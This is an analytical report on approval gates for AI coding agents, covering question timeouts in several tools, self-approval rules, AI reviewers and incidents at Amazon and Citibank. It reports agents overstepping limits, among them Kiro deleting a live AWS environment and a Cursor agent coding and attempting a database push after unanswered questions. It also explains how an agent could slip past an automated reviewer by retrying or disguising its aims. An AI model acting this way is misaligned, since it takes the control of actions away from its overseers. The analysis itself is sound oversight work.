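Software teams use pull requests as a form of approval gate. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main version. AI coding tools have greatly increased the number of pull requests, so code review is a useful test of how human checking changes as volume rises.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it after ten months. By then the total volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer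 had about twice as much to do.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and simply approved the rest. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, but the approval leaves no evidence that they did.

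Careful review also remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took more than 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved only because more changes bypassed this kind of review, some through automatic approval.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is some evidence that the lost human reviews had not been catching many serious faults, or that AI reviewers caught them instead. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem, and miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with unlimited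 tool budgets and many new projects.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied a much larger sample of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They compared the period before AI reviewers joined each project with two later periods, one in which language models commented on the code and another in which agents could also look up the rest of the project and run tools. Review time per thousand lines of code fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in the agent period for projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 for projects that moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly for projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models.

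This measure may exaggerate the gain in speed. It divides time by the size of the change, so a project that starts making larger changes looks faster even if each decision takes as long as before. In the two groups that became faster, the reviews involving agents did tend to be of larger changes.

Zhong and colleagues assessed quality by counting "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. At least one appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only humans reviewed and in 78% to 94% of those that AI also reviewed. Most of the difference came from one sign, repeated reliance on the same reviewer, which is counted when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that uses a single AI reviewer for everything automatically meets that definition, so the result doesn't show that more faults got through. It does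 identify a real source of correlated errors, because any blind spot in that AI reviewer affects every change.

Zhong and colleagues also found that in the faster arrangements, the agent inspected the code and posted a summary in 75% to 95% of cases, after which a human typically added one short comment. One reviewer admitted to being unable to reproduce the bug but wrote that "the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. It had formally received two reviews, but the human's was mostly an endorsement of the agent's.

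Often no human reviews the code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.6% of agent-written pull requests with a recorded review had been reviewed only by other agents. The figure for human-written pull requests in the same projects was 52.9%, so the projects don't seem to reserve human reviewers for AI-written code. Maintainers may also read changes without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often somebody other than the author reviewed a change in open-source AI projects, which is a rough test of separation of duties. Among contributors it classes as operating fleets of agents, the rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

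AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the workload of human reviewers either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviewing still struggled with the volume. The researchers suggest that overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt AI review. If so, the survey can't show whether these teams would have struggled more without it.

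### When a second check repays its cost

In the geriatric trial, a single check saved 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses compared with double-checking, but allowed 0.86 more errors. The second check therefore took about 20 hours of nursing time for each error it prevented. Koyama and colleagues note that only 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm, so preventing one harmful error took roughly 500 to 2,000 hours. The true figure is lower if the trial missed many errors.

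If double reading of mammograms adds as much to cancer detection as it did in Denmark, and cancer is as common as in the Swedish trial's control group, finding one additional cancer takes about 1,450 second readings. At a minute each, those readings take 24 hours of a radiologist's time. Second readings and second medication checks therefore take similar amounts of time for each mistake they prevent, but a missed cancer is far more serious than most medication errors. Optional double-checking in Sydney took only a little over an hour of the second nurse's time per error avoided, if the checks caused the reduction in errors.

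The checks that worked were also more independent than those that didn't. In the Danish programme, the first two radiologists each reached a verdict without seeing the other's, and a third person had to resolve any conflict. The Sydney nurses usually heard the answer before checking it, and many of the developers in Zhong's data read an agent's summary first. The comparison is imperfect because reading images is also a radiologist's main task, while nurses check doses between interruptions. Even so, it agrees with the laboratory evidence for hiding the first verdict and setting aside time for review. Few companies can do that for every request, which is another reason to reserve second checks for the riskiest ones.

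A company can also test whether its second administrators are approving requests without reading them. With the error rates assumed earlier, a second administrator who reads each request properly would refuse about 5% of those the first has approved, and most of the refused requests would be sound. The chance that this administrator would refuse none of 100 requests is about one in 200. An administrator who does refuse none is either signing without reading or much better than assumed at recognising sound requests. The company could find out which by planting a few fake harmful requests and checking whether the administrator refuses them.

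## What AI coding tools do about unanswered prompts and self-approval

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and the code editor Cursor all stop to ask their users for decisions, often when the user is in another window or away from the desk. Their timeouts are very different. Tools also differ in whether the person who started an agent can approve its work.

### Claude Code's 60-second timer

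Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets the model pause during a task and offer the user a choice of answers. The question used to stay on the screen until the user responded, but in version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, the tool stopped waiting after 60 seconds. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on a developer's inspection of the program, the tool then sent the model a message that the user might be away, with the instruction to "proceed using your best judgment".

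The screen showed a countdown only for the last 20 seconds. If a user had answered part of a longer question before stepping away, the tool submitted that part and the model guessed the rest.

The release notes listed thirty changes but omitted this one. A user filed a complaint on 2 July, which drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. The only way to turn the timer off was an undocumented setting, which users shared in the comments. About two days later, Anthropic released version 2.1.200. According to its release notes, questions no longer continue by default, and users can opt into a timeout.

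The timer is still available as an option. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, gives the default as "never" and lists 60 seconds, five minutes and ten minutes among the alternatives. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a developer can't impose the timer on a team through a shared project file. By Tsukuboshi's account, the program adopts whichever option is already selected on the screen when time runs out, whereas nocode.tech describes an earlier version in which the model used its own judgement. It is worth testing which of the two happens before relying on the timer, because a user can know the answer in advance only if the program adopts the selected option.

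Anthropic later blocked another way to set the timer. If a separate program runs Claude Code and answers its questions, Claude Code now rejects any answer that sets an undocumented away-from-keyboard timeout.

Thariq, the engineer who built the question tool and made the change, explained it on Hacker News. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer liked it. He apologised for how it was released and agreed that it should have been optional and in the release notes. He said he had not really meant the tool to be a safety gate, but realised that some users were treating it as one.

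He had a good reason, as several people in the same discussion had left an agent with hours of work and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. Others replied that 60 seconds was far too short. One had turned to a second monitor to look up the answer in the product documentation, and the agent had continued without it before they turned back.

Some users also asked whether a second person had approved the change before its release. Thariq replied that he had made the decision and shipped it, which leaves open whether anyone reviewed it. A colleague could easily have noticed the missing release note, but might not have objected to the timer itself. According to notes by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its own employees first. Employees who run long unattended jobs would tend to like the timer for the same reason its author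 did, so asking more of them would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Questions and permission requests

The timer never applied to permission requests, which Claude Code makes before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. The claim in nocode.tech's title that Claude Code "auto-approved actions" is therefore wrong for anyone who still had those requests switched on. Suppose the agent cleaning up after the database move asks whether to delete only the old database or its backups too. If nobody answers and the agent decides to delete both, it still has to request permission to run the deletion commands, and those requests wait for an answer.

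A fixed rule in the software triggers a permission request, whatever the model thinks of the command, while the model asks a question only when it has a doubt it considers worth raising. An agent that is sure the old database is obsolete will not ask about it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the helper agents that a main agent starts can't use the question tool at all. The tool would therefore be an unreliable gate even if every question waited forever for an answer.

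But many users have switched permission requests off or allowed whole categories of commands in advance. nocode.tech points out that, for them, a question may be the only point at which a person has any say. Anthropic describes the setting that skips all permission prompts as unsafe in most situations, but these users arguably accepted that risk only while questions still waited for an answer. The update changed that without notice.

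A commenter on Hacker News argued that the question tool handles three things (authorisation, missing information and preference) and that they shouldn't share a timeout. This is a useful division. If the agent asks whether to call a new column "status" or "state", a wrong guess takes a minute to fix. If it asks which of two servers is the live one, it needs a fact that it can't get by good judgement, and a wrong guess could do a lot of damage. If it asks whether it may delete something, only a yes should count as permission. Under the cost rule for timeouts, the agent can reasonably choose the column name itself after a minute without a reply, but it should wait for an answer to the other two questions.

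Sorting the questions is difficult. If the agent labels its own questions, it will mislabel any decision whose importance it underestimates. It would be safer for the software to check what the agent does next and require permission for any deletion or change to a live system, whatever the agent has asked beforehand. This is an ordinary permission rule that works only for users who leave it on.

According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, questions and permission requests both pause the agent indefinitely until the user answers. A sample program treats any input other than "y" as a refusal. If the wait might outlast the program running the agent, the program can save the session, shut down, and resume when the user responds. This removes most of the technical reasons for a short timer, although the user still loses the hours the agent could have spent working.

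### Plans and questions that settle themselves

Google's Jules writes a plan before it writes any code, and the user can comment on the plan or approve it. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules eventually approves the plan itself if the user navigates away. The document presents this as a convenience and doesn't give the length of the timer. Unlike the change to Claude Code, this behaviour is documented, so users can find out about it before they leave.

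The default is also defensible because Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, so a bad plan will usually just waste some computing time and produce code that somebody has to throw away. When a mistake does so little harm and waiting for approval would lose a working day, going ahead can be the better policy. This argument depends on someone examining the code before it goes into use. If a user lets the plan be approved automatically and then merges the result without reading it, nobody has reviewed either the plan or the code.

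In January 2026, Google added a second AI agent to review plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. The announcement doesn't define a failure, describe the comparison, or specify whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If 200 of every 1,000 tasks had failed before, a relative reduction would prevent 19 failures and a reduction in percentage points would prevent 95. The figure measures task failures, which aren't necessarily harmful, and compares the critic with no review rather than with review by a person.

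The critic rewrites plans as well as judging them. That may well produce better plans, but it means the critic has partly written the plan that goes ahead. Under strict separation of duties, a third party would have to approve the revised version.

Codex has had a question timer too. Its questions can include an optional time limit, according to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for agents. When the limit passes, the program showing the question may settle it without the user. In Codex's planning mode, users saw a 60-second countdown, after which Codex chose an answer itself. As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI offered no setting to turn the timer off.

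The model fills in that field, so the agent asking the question also decides how long the user has to answer it. This is a strange arrangement for a gate, because the agent it is meant to hold back controls when to continue without an answer. Mercer suggests instructing Codex never to set a limit, but some users found that it still did. A more dependable fix is a small script that deletes the field from every question before the user sees it. The guide warns that an unattended task may then wait forever, and suggests permitting a default only for choices that change nothing, such as which document to read first.

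Timers on questions can also affect approval requests if both use the same channel. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes how Codex may request approval for an action in a connected app, such as changing a shared document, by sending a question with the options "Accept", "Decline" and "Cancel". Adding a timer to every question on that channel would unintentionally turn these approvals into fail-open gates, so the software has to distinguish them from other questions.

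In September 2026, OpenAI was testing a version of Codex that keeps questions in a list while the agent does other work (Vaughan, 2026, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*). The user can answer several questions together, and Codex saves a half-written answer if the connection drops. New questions still show a countdown, but it disappears when the user opens the question. If the window is too small to show all the options, the user can't submit an answer until it is larger.

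This design solves Thariq's problem without treating silence as an answer, but the agent may spend an hour building on a guess that the user then rejects. Vaughan doesn't mention any rule that work depending on the answer must wait for it. Errico's specification does require this for actions that the software has paused.

### Cursor's 15-second refusal

Cursor's agent can edit code in Agent mode but not in Plan mode, and it asks the user before switching between them. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on the company's forum, a user described explicitly asking for a plan, moving to another task, and returning to a message from the agent that the user had rejected Plan mode. A reply in the thread confirmed that these requests expire after 15 seconds, and that the agent then receives a rejection if the user is in another program.

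Fifteen seconds is very little time to answer a request to switch modes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with a conventional approval prompt took 16.3 seconds, and those volunteers were already looking at the screen. Deciding whether to switch modes is probably easier, but the user first has to notice the request. Cursor can send a notification, but that doesn't extend the deadline.

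Whether an automatic refusal is safe here depends on whether the agent is asking to enter or leave Plan mode. If nobody answers a request to leave, the agent remains unable to edit and the gate has failed closed, but if nobody answers a request to enter, the agent can still change the code. In *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a user of an earlier version reported that an unanswered request to enter Plan mode eventually disappeared and the agent carried out the work without planning it first. Designers of a fail-closed gate therefore need to consider what the agent can still do after a refusal.

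The reply about the 15-second limit offered two workarounds. Users can select Plan mode before sending the task, which is sensible. They can also turn on automatic approval of all mode changes, including the one that lets the agent start editing. Someone who only wanted more time to approve a plan may end up removing the check on leaving Plan mode.

A very short fail-closed timer can therefore let more harmful actions through. Suppose that reviewers approve 20% of harmful requests when they have time to answer, and that a short timer makes half of all requests expire. Users who keep the gate then approve 10% of harmful requests, while users who switch to automatic approval approve all of them. If more than one user in nine switches, and each receives as many requests as the other users, the short timer lets through more harmful requests overall than a gate that waits for an answer.

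Some evidence suggests that users react to friction this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at OpenAI used Codex. Some switched to a mode with no restrictions. A sizeable minority had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. They were reacting to frequent interruptions rather than short deadlines, but a user who keeps missing a deadline has at least as much reason to be annoyed.

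Cursor's refusals also gave the agent false information. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user who had told the agent to start work missed its request to leave Plan mode. Cursor then told the agent that the user had rejected the switch and that it must not try again, and the agent remained stuck. Codex handles timeouts better when an AI reviewer replaces the person. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an action doesn't run if the review times out or breaks down, and the log lists "Timed out" and "Denied" as separate outcomes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the agent is told a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

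Cursor, by contrast, let the agent continue when a clarifying question went unanswered. In February 2026, a user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent had asked about a plan, received no answer, and gone on to build it while still in Plan mode. The user said it had also tried to push changes to a database. Staff called this a known issue, and the best workaround they could offer was to answer in time.

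By June, staff believed they had removed the timer. The user in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* then tested it by leaving the question alone, selecting an option without confirming it, and leaving an answer half-typed. The question timed out in all three cases, and the agent received a message that the user had skipped it. The question stayed on the screen, so the user could keep choosing answers that the agent would never receive.

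The agent receives the same message whether a person skips a question or the timer runs out, so the message doesn't show whether the person chose not to answer or was away. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes delays of between 44 seconds and about three hours. A user who once had three hours to answer may reasonably expect that long again. In *askTool timeout should be disableable*, another user described feeling pressure to read the agent's explanation and answer as fast as possible, even while sitting in front of the screen. A timer can therefore worsen review of the requests that people do answer.

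Staff confirmed several of these failures, but the user in June still had the problem in a version that staff thought they had fixed. Nobody has published how many questions expire or how often the agent then does something harmful. The attempted database push is the most serious event in these threads, and the user reported no damage from it. The 384 reactions to Claude Code's timer measure annoyance rather than harm.

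### Deployment approvals that wait for days

Older software for releasing new versions of a program waits much longer for a response. In AWS's CodePipeline, a release can stop at a manual approval step. If nobody responds within seven days (the default), the step fails and the release doesn't go ahead. GitHub lets a team require a reviewer's approval for releases to a protected environment, such as the servers that customers use. An unanswered request fails after 30 days.

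| Prompt | How long it waits | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, change of mode | 15 seconds | Refusal |
| Claude Code 2.1.198, question | 60 seconds | Agent continues |
| Codex, question with a time limit | 60 seconds in users' reports | Codex may choose an answer |
| Jules, plan | Unspecified | Jules approves the plan |
| AWS CodePipeline, release | 7 days by default | Release fails |
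| GitHub environment, release | 30 days | Release fails |
| Claude Code since 2.1.200, question or permission request | No limit by default | Agent stays paused |

With limits this long, hardly any request expires just because the reviewer is busy. In the earlier queue model, even a reviewer who receives ten requests an hour has practically no chance of missing a seven-day deadline. If a release does expire, the team probably forgot it or no longer wanted it, and refusing it does little harm in either case.

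Waiting also does little harm to a release, because the new version is already finished and the old one keeps serving customers. A coding agent has to wait with most of its task still to do. This explains why its designers are tempted to use short timers, but it doesn't justify Cursor's refusals after a short timeout, which stop the work just as waiting does and also make the user start again.

With a long time limit, a request can be out of date by the time someone approves it. A reviewer who approves a release on the twenty-ninth day is approving code that the team tested a month ago, for servers that may have changed since. The approval screen should show how old the request is.

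On GitHub, a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers for an environment, but any one of them can approve the release. Listing more reviewers makes a quick answer more likely without adding a second opinion. GitHub can also prevent people from approving releases they started themselves, but a team that wants this separation of duties has to turn the option on.

### Who can approve code that Copilot wrote

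GitHub's rules for ordinary code changes are stricter about self-approval. A team can require one or more people to approve a pull request before anyone merges it, and the author can't be one of them. When Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent, opens a pull request, excluding only the author would still let the developer who gave Copilot the task approve it, so GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval towards the requirement.

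Suppose a team of two, Lena and Omar, requires one approval. Lena asks Copilot to write the script that moves customer orders to the new database, and Copilot opens a pull request. She can leave comments, but even if she is satisfied with the script, Omar has to approve it before she can merge it. The same would be true if she had written it herself. Without GitHub's rule, she could have avoided his review by having Copilot write the script, and the team would have checked AI-written code less than its own.

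If the team requires two approvals, nobody can merge the script by the normal route, because only one person is eligible to approve it. Lena and Omar may then lower the requirement or use administrator rights to bypass it. In a team this small, both probably have those rights, so the rule works only if they choose to follow it.

If Omar reads the script, finds a fault and asks Copilot to correct it, he has requested part of the change himself. A strict reading of the rule would exclude him too, leaving the team with no approver. He can avoid this by describing the fault to Lena and letting her ask Copilot to fix it, although the code and the two people involved would be the same.

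The rule is based on the account that requested the change, which may not belong to the person who wanted it. If Lena writes the instructions and Omar gives them to Copilot from his account, Omar counts as the requester and Lena can approve her own idea. In a team of two, this could happen without any intention to cheat, for example because Omar happened to have Copilot open.

### When an AI system supplies the approval

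In September 2026, GitHub added an option, off by default, to count Copilot's review of a pull request as a required approval. Its effect depends heavily on how many approvals the team requires.

| Lena asked Copilot for the change | Copilot's review doesn't count | Copilot's review counts |
|---|---|---|
| One approval required | Omar | Omar or Copilot |
| Two approvals required | Impossible | Omar and Copilot |

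When the team requires two approvals, Omar and Copilot form a 2-of-2 quorum. With the error rates assumed earlier, this quorum lets through less than half as many harmful changes as Omar would alone, even if his errors and Copilot's have a correlation of 0.3. The option therefore gives a second check to a team that would otherwise be too small to have one.

When one approval is enough, the same option weakens the approval requirement, because either Copilot or Omar can then approve a merge alone (a 1-of-2 rule). Copilot will usually answer long before Omar does. On GitHub, a reviewer can normally block a merge by requesting changes, but Omar can't block one that happened before he looked. A team that turns the option on should also require one more approval.

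If Copilot both wrote and reviewed the script, Lena may be the only person involved. The review still provides a partial second opinion, because it starts afresh and looks for faults instead of trying to finish the task, so it may catch a slip the writing agent made. But both agents come from one company and work from Lena's description of the task. If she forgot to mention the service that still uses the old database, neither has any particular reason to look for it. Even leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and two agents built on the same model could well share more of them.

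OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex gives a better idea of how an AI approver performs, though it judges an agent's individual actions rather than finished code. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely, and it needs approval for anything outside. With automatic review on, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve the action. It sees the user's messages, the relevant commands and their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's private reasoning.

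Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked for approval of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. People therefore faced three interruptions instead of 720.

| Test of the automatic reviewer | Result |
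|---|---|
| Requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Invented cases in which the agent overreached | Denied 90.3% |
| Invented attacks that aimed to run hostile code or steal data | Denied 99.3% |
| Invented attacks of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | Denied 90.2% |

On these figures, the reviewer wrongly approves about one overreaching action in ten, and wrongly refuses fewer than one sound action in a hundred if the users' own approvals were right. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The two tests used different cases, and each company was arguing for its own automated check, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that an automated reviewer can screen actions better than a person who has stopped reading the prompts.

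An agent can also keep asking an AI reviewer after a denial. If the reviewer misses 9.7% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, an agent that makes ten different attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, which lowers the figure to 26%. The agent could reset that count by mixing in harmless requests, but Codex also stops it after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that recognises a dangerous deletion once will probably recognise a reworded version.

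If Codex's automated reviewer denies an action that the user wants, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer sees this approval when it reviews the action again, but may still deny it. An action that the reviewer has denied once therefore needs approval from both the user and the reviewer, while the other 99% need only the reviewer's approval.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberately attacked the reviewer found ways to mislead it, and that an agent hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless. Actions inside the sandbox also never reach the reviewer, so if the developer has given the agent access to the old database from there, the deletion needs no approval.

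An AI reviewer also weakens separation of duties if developers can write its instructions themselves. OpenAI lets individual users supply their own policy for the reviewer, although a policy set by their company takes precedence. Without a company policy, a developer tired of refusals could tell the reviewer that deleting old databases is routine, and the log would show an approval by a separate agent. The company should therefore set the policy itself and, as with any other change, bar developers from approving their own changes to it.

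## Incident reports of missing and mistaken approvals

In December 2025 Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally, deleted part of a live Amazon system. No second person had to approve the change. In two larger failures, at Citibank and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several people all approved the wrong thing. For each incident it helps to ask whether the organisation required a second approval, whether that approval was independent of the first, and whether the approvers could see what the action would do.

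### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

AWS Cost Explorer lets customers track their spending on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes to a system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This can be a sensible way to repair a test system, but customers of a live system lose service until the rebuild is finished.

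The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected.

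The two accounts mostly disagree about what to call the cause. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions will have too much access if the engineer does. Amazon is right that the engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, but that doesn't show a person would have been as likely to choose deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and nobody outside the company can check that without its figures.

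Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in another part of Amazon. The date is also uncertain, since The Standard places both outages in December, while Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, describes the Q Developer outage as the earlier of the two. Too little is public about the incident to draw any conclusion about approvals.

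At least two approval steps could have stopped the December deletion. The first was Kiro's own prompt. By default, Kiro prompts its user for approval before taking any action, and we don't know whether the engineer approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to prompt. The prompt could only have gone to the engineer who gave Kiro the task, so it offered no separation of duties. The second was a colleague's approval, which the engineer apparently didn't need because of their role.

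Amazon then introduced several safeguards, including staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". As The Stack observed, the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. It also matters whether the peer reviews access or actions. Suppose a colleague approves an engineer to work on Cost Explorer for the afternoon. If the engineer's agent decides an hour later to delete the environment, the colleague never sees that decision. A peer who reviewed each change would see it, but would have far more to read.

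A peer who saw the command might still have approved it, and correcting the engineer's role might have prevented the deletion without taking any reviewer's time. Amazon made several changes together, so if no similar incidents follow, that won't show which changes helped.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had separate problems three months later. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives details of two:

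| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What shoppers lost | Correct delivery times at checkout | 6.3 million orders |
| Other reported damage | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | Roytburg mentions six hours without checkout, account details or prices |
| Reported cause | Partly Amazon's AI tool Q | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, presumably the one on 2 March. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause unrelated to AI, which is a generous reading of those facts. Its other explanation, that its systems allowed the error to have a "broader impact than it should have", is more useful.

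A second reviewer who checked the change against the same wiki, or asked the same tool, would have had the same wrong information and might not have caught that error. The company could have limited how many shoppers a new change reaches at first, which would have reduced the damage even if everybody had approved it.

On 5 March, somebody made a change affecting millions of shoppers without going through the formal approval process. It led to about fifty times as many lost orders as the earlier outage. By Amazon's account, AI apparently had no part in the change, so an approval rule only for AI-assisted changes would not have covered it.

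### A rule about systems or a rule about AI

After these incidents, Amazon reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review a change before making it. They also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system that applied the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, said the measures were temporary and introduced "controlled friction".

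The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this (Rogelberg, 2026), and in its own statement it also denies the broader claim that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

That denial is compatible with the 90-day rule. The reported two-reviewer requirement depends on which system an engineer is changing and applies whether or not they used AI, so Amazon could have required more approvals for its most important systems without adding any specifically for AI-assisted work. An engineer who used AI on one of those systems would still have needed the extra reviewer.

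A rule based on the affected system is also easier to enforce, because the software can identify that system but may not be able to detect whether an AI tool helped with the change. The engineer who followed bad advice from the wiki may have typed the change personally, and might not have considered it AI-assisted.

The other advantage of the reported 90-day rule is that it made engineers use the approval tool. A second reviewer can't catch changes that bypass review. At the earlier error rates of 20% for one reviewer and 4% for two, if half of all harmful changes bypass review, 60% get through with one reviewer and 52% with two. Sending every change to one reviewer would reduce this to 20%. At these error rates, requiring review of every change stops more harmful changes than adding a second reviewer whenever more than a sixth of them would otherwise bypass review.

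### What the two-reviewer rule may have cost

There don't seem to be any published results from the 90 days. Without knowing how many changes the second reviewers stopped, how many sound changes they delayed or how long they took, we can only estimate whether the rule was worthwhile.

Suppose each of the 335 systems normally gets five changes a day, and the rule adds one reviewer to each change, who spends 15 minutes on it at $100 an hour. The extra reviews would cost about $3.8 million over 90 days. If Amazon loses $2 on each lost order, an outage like the one on 5 March costs $12.6 million, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they had at least a 30% chance of preventing one such outage. This estimate leaves out the cost of delaying good changes, which could easily be larger than the reviewers' wages. It also assumes that shoppers who couldn't order never came back, although many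 probably did.

Reviewers were already busy. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes an employee who told the Financial Times that "our workload is increasing" and called the daily work "untenable". Engineers also reported more incidents that needed an urgent response, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Amazon denies that its job cuts contributed to the disruption.

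These complaints describe conditions when the rule began, so they don't measure its effects. They are some evidence that the second reviewers lacked time to read carefully. The overloaded reviewers that He and colleagues studied mostly coped by approving more changes without comment.

### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank did require additional approvals, and its staff gave them. In August 2020 the bank was collecting the cosmetics company Revlon's payments on a $1.8 billion loan and passing them on to the lenders. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) recounted the events in *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, relying largely on the trial judge's findings.

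A few lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one. Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, which LexBlog puts at $7.8 million. The principal, the money originally lent, was not due for another three years.

Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, made this simple instruction awkward to carry out. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan, then divert the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" to keep it from leaving the bank.

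By default, Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank. Staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to stop the principal from leaving. This instruction was in the bank's manual, with the word "ALL" in capitals.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, the "maker", entered it, and Arokia Raj, the "checker", verified it. Both worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India. Vincent Fratta, a senior manager in Delaware, gave the final approval. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

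Ravi built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and set only that field. He emailed Raj that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. Raj checked the transaction, reached the same wrong conclusion, and passed it to Fratta with a note that the principal was "set to Wash". The bank sent the lenders about $900 million of its own and Revlon's money.

The approvals were separate, but they weren't independent in the way the quorum calculations assume. The three men shared a false belief about the software, and each message told the next person what to expect. The nurses in Sydney also heard the answer before they checked it. But hiding the earlier messages might not have helped at Citibank, because Raj and Fratta would still have believed that one field was enough.

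It is harder to say whether the approvers saw the true action. They could see the settings, including the incomplete entry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reproduces a screen that clearly shows the principal directed to an internal account, but an approver had to know that the two other fields mattered too to spot the mistake.

A better screen would have compared the money leaving the bank with the money Revlon had supplied. The first was more than a hundred times the second, so an approver could have seen the problem without knowing anything about the three fields. Software could also have held any payment with such a large gap. That rule would sometimes stop a payment that a bank meant to make from its own funds, but a short delay matters little when the gap is nearly $900 million.

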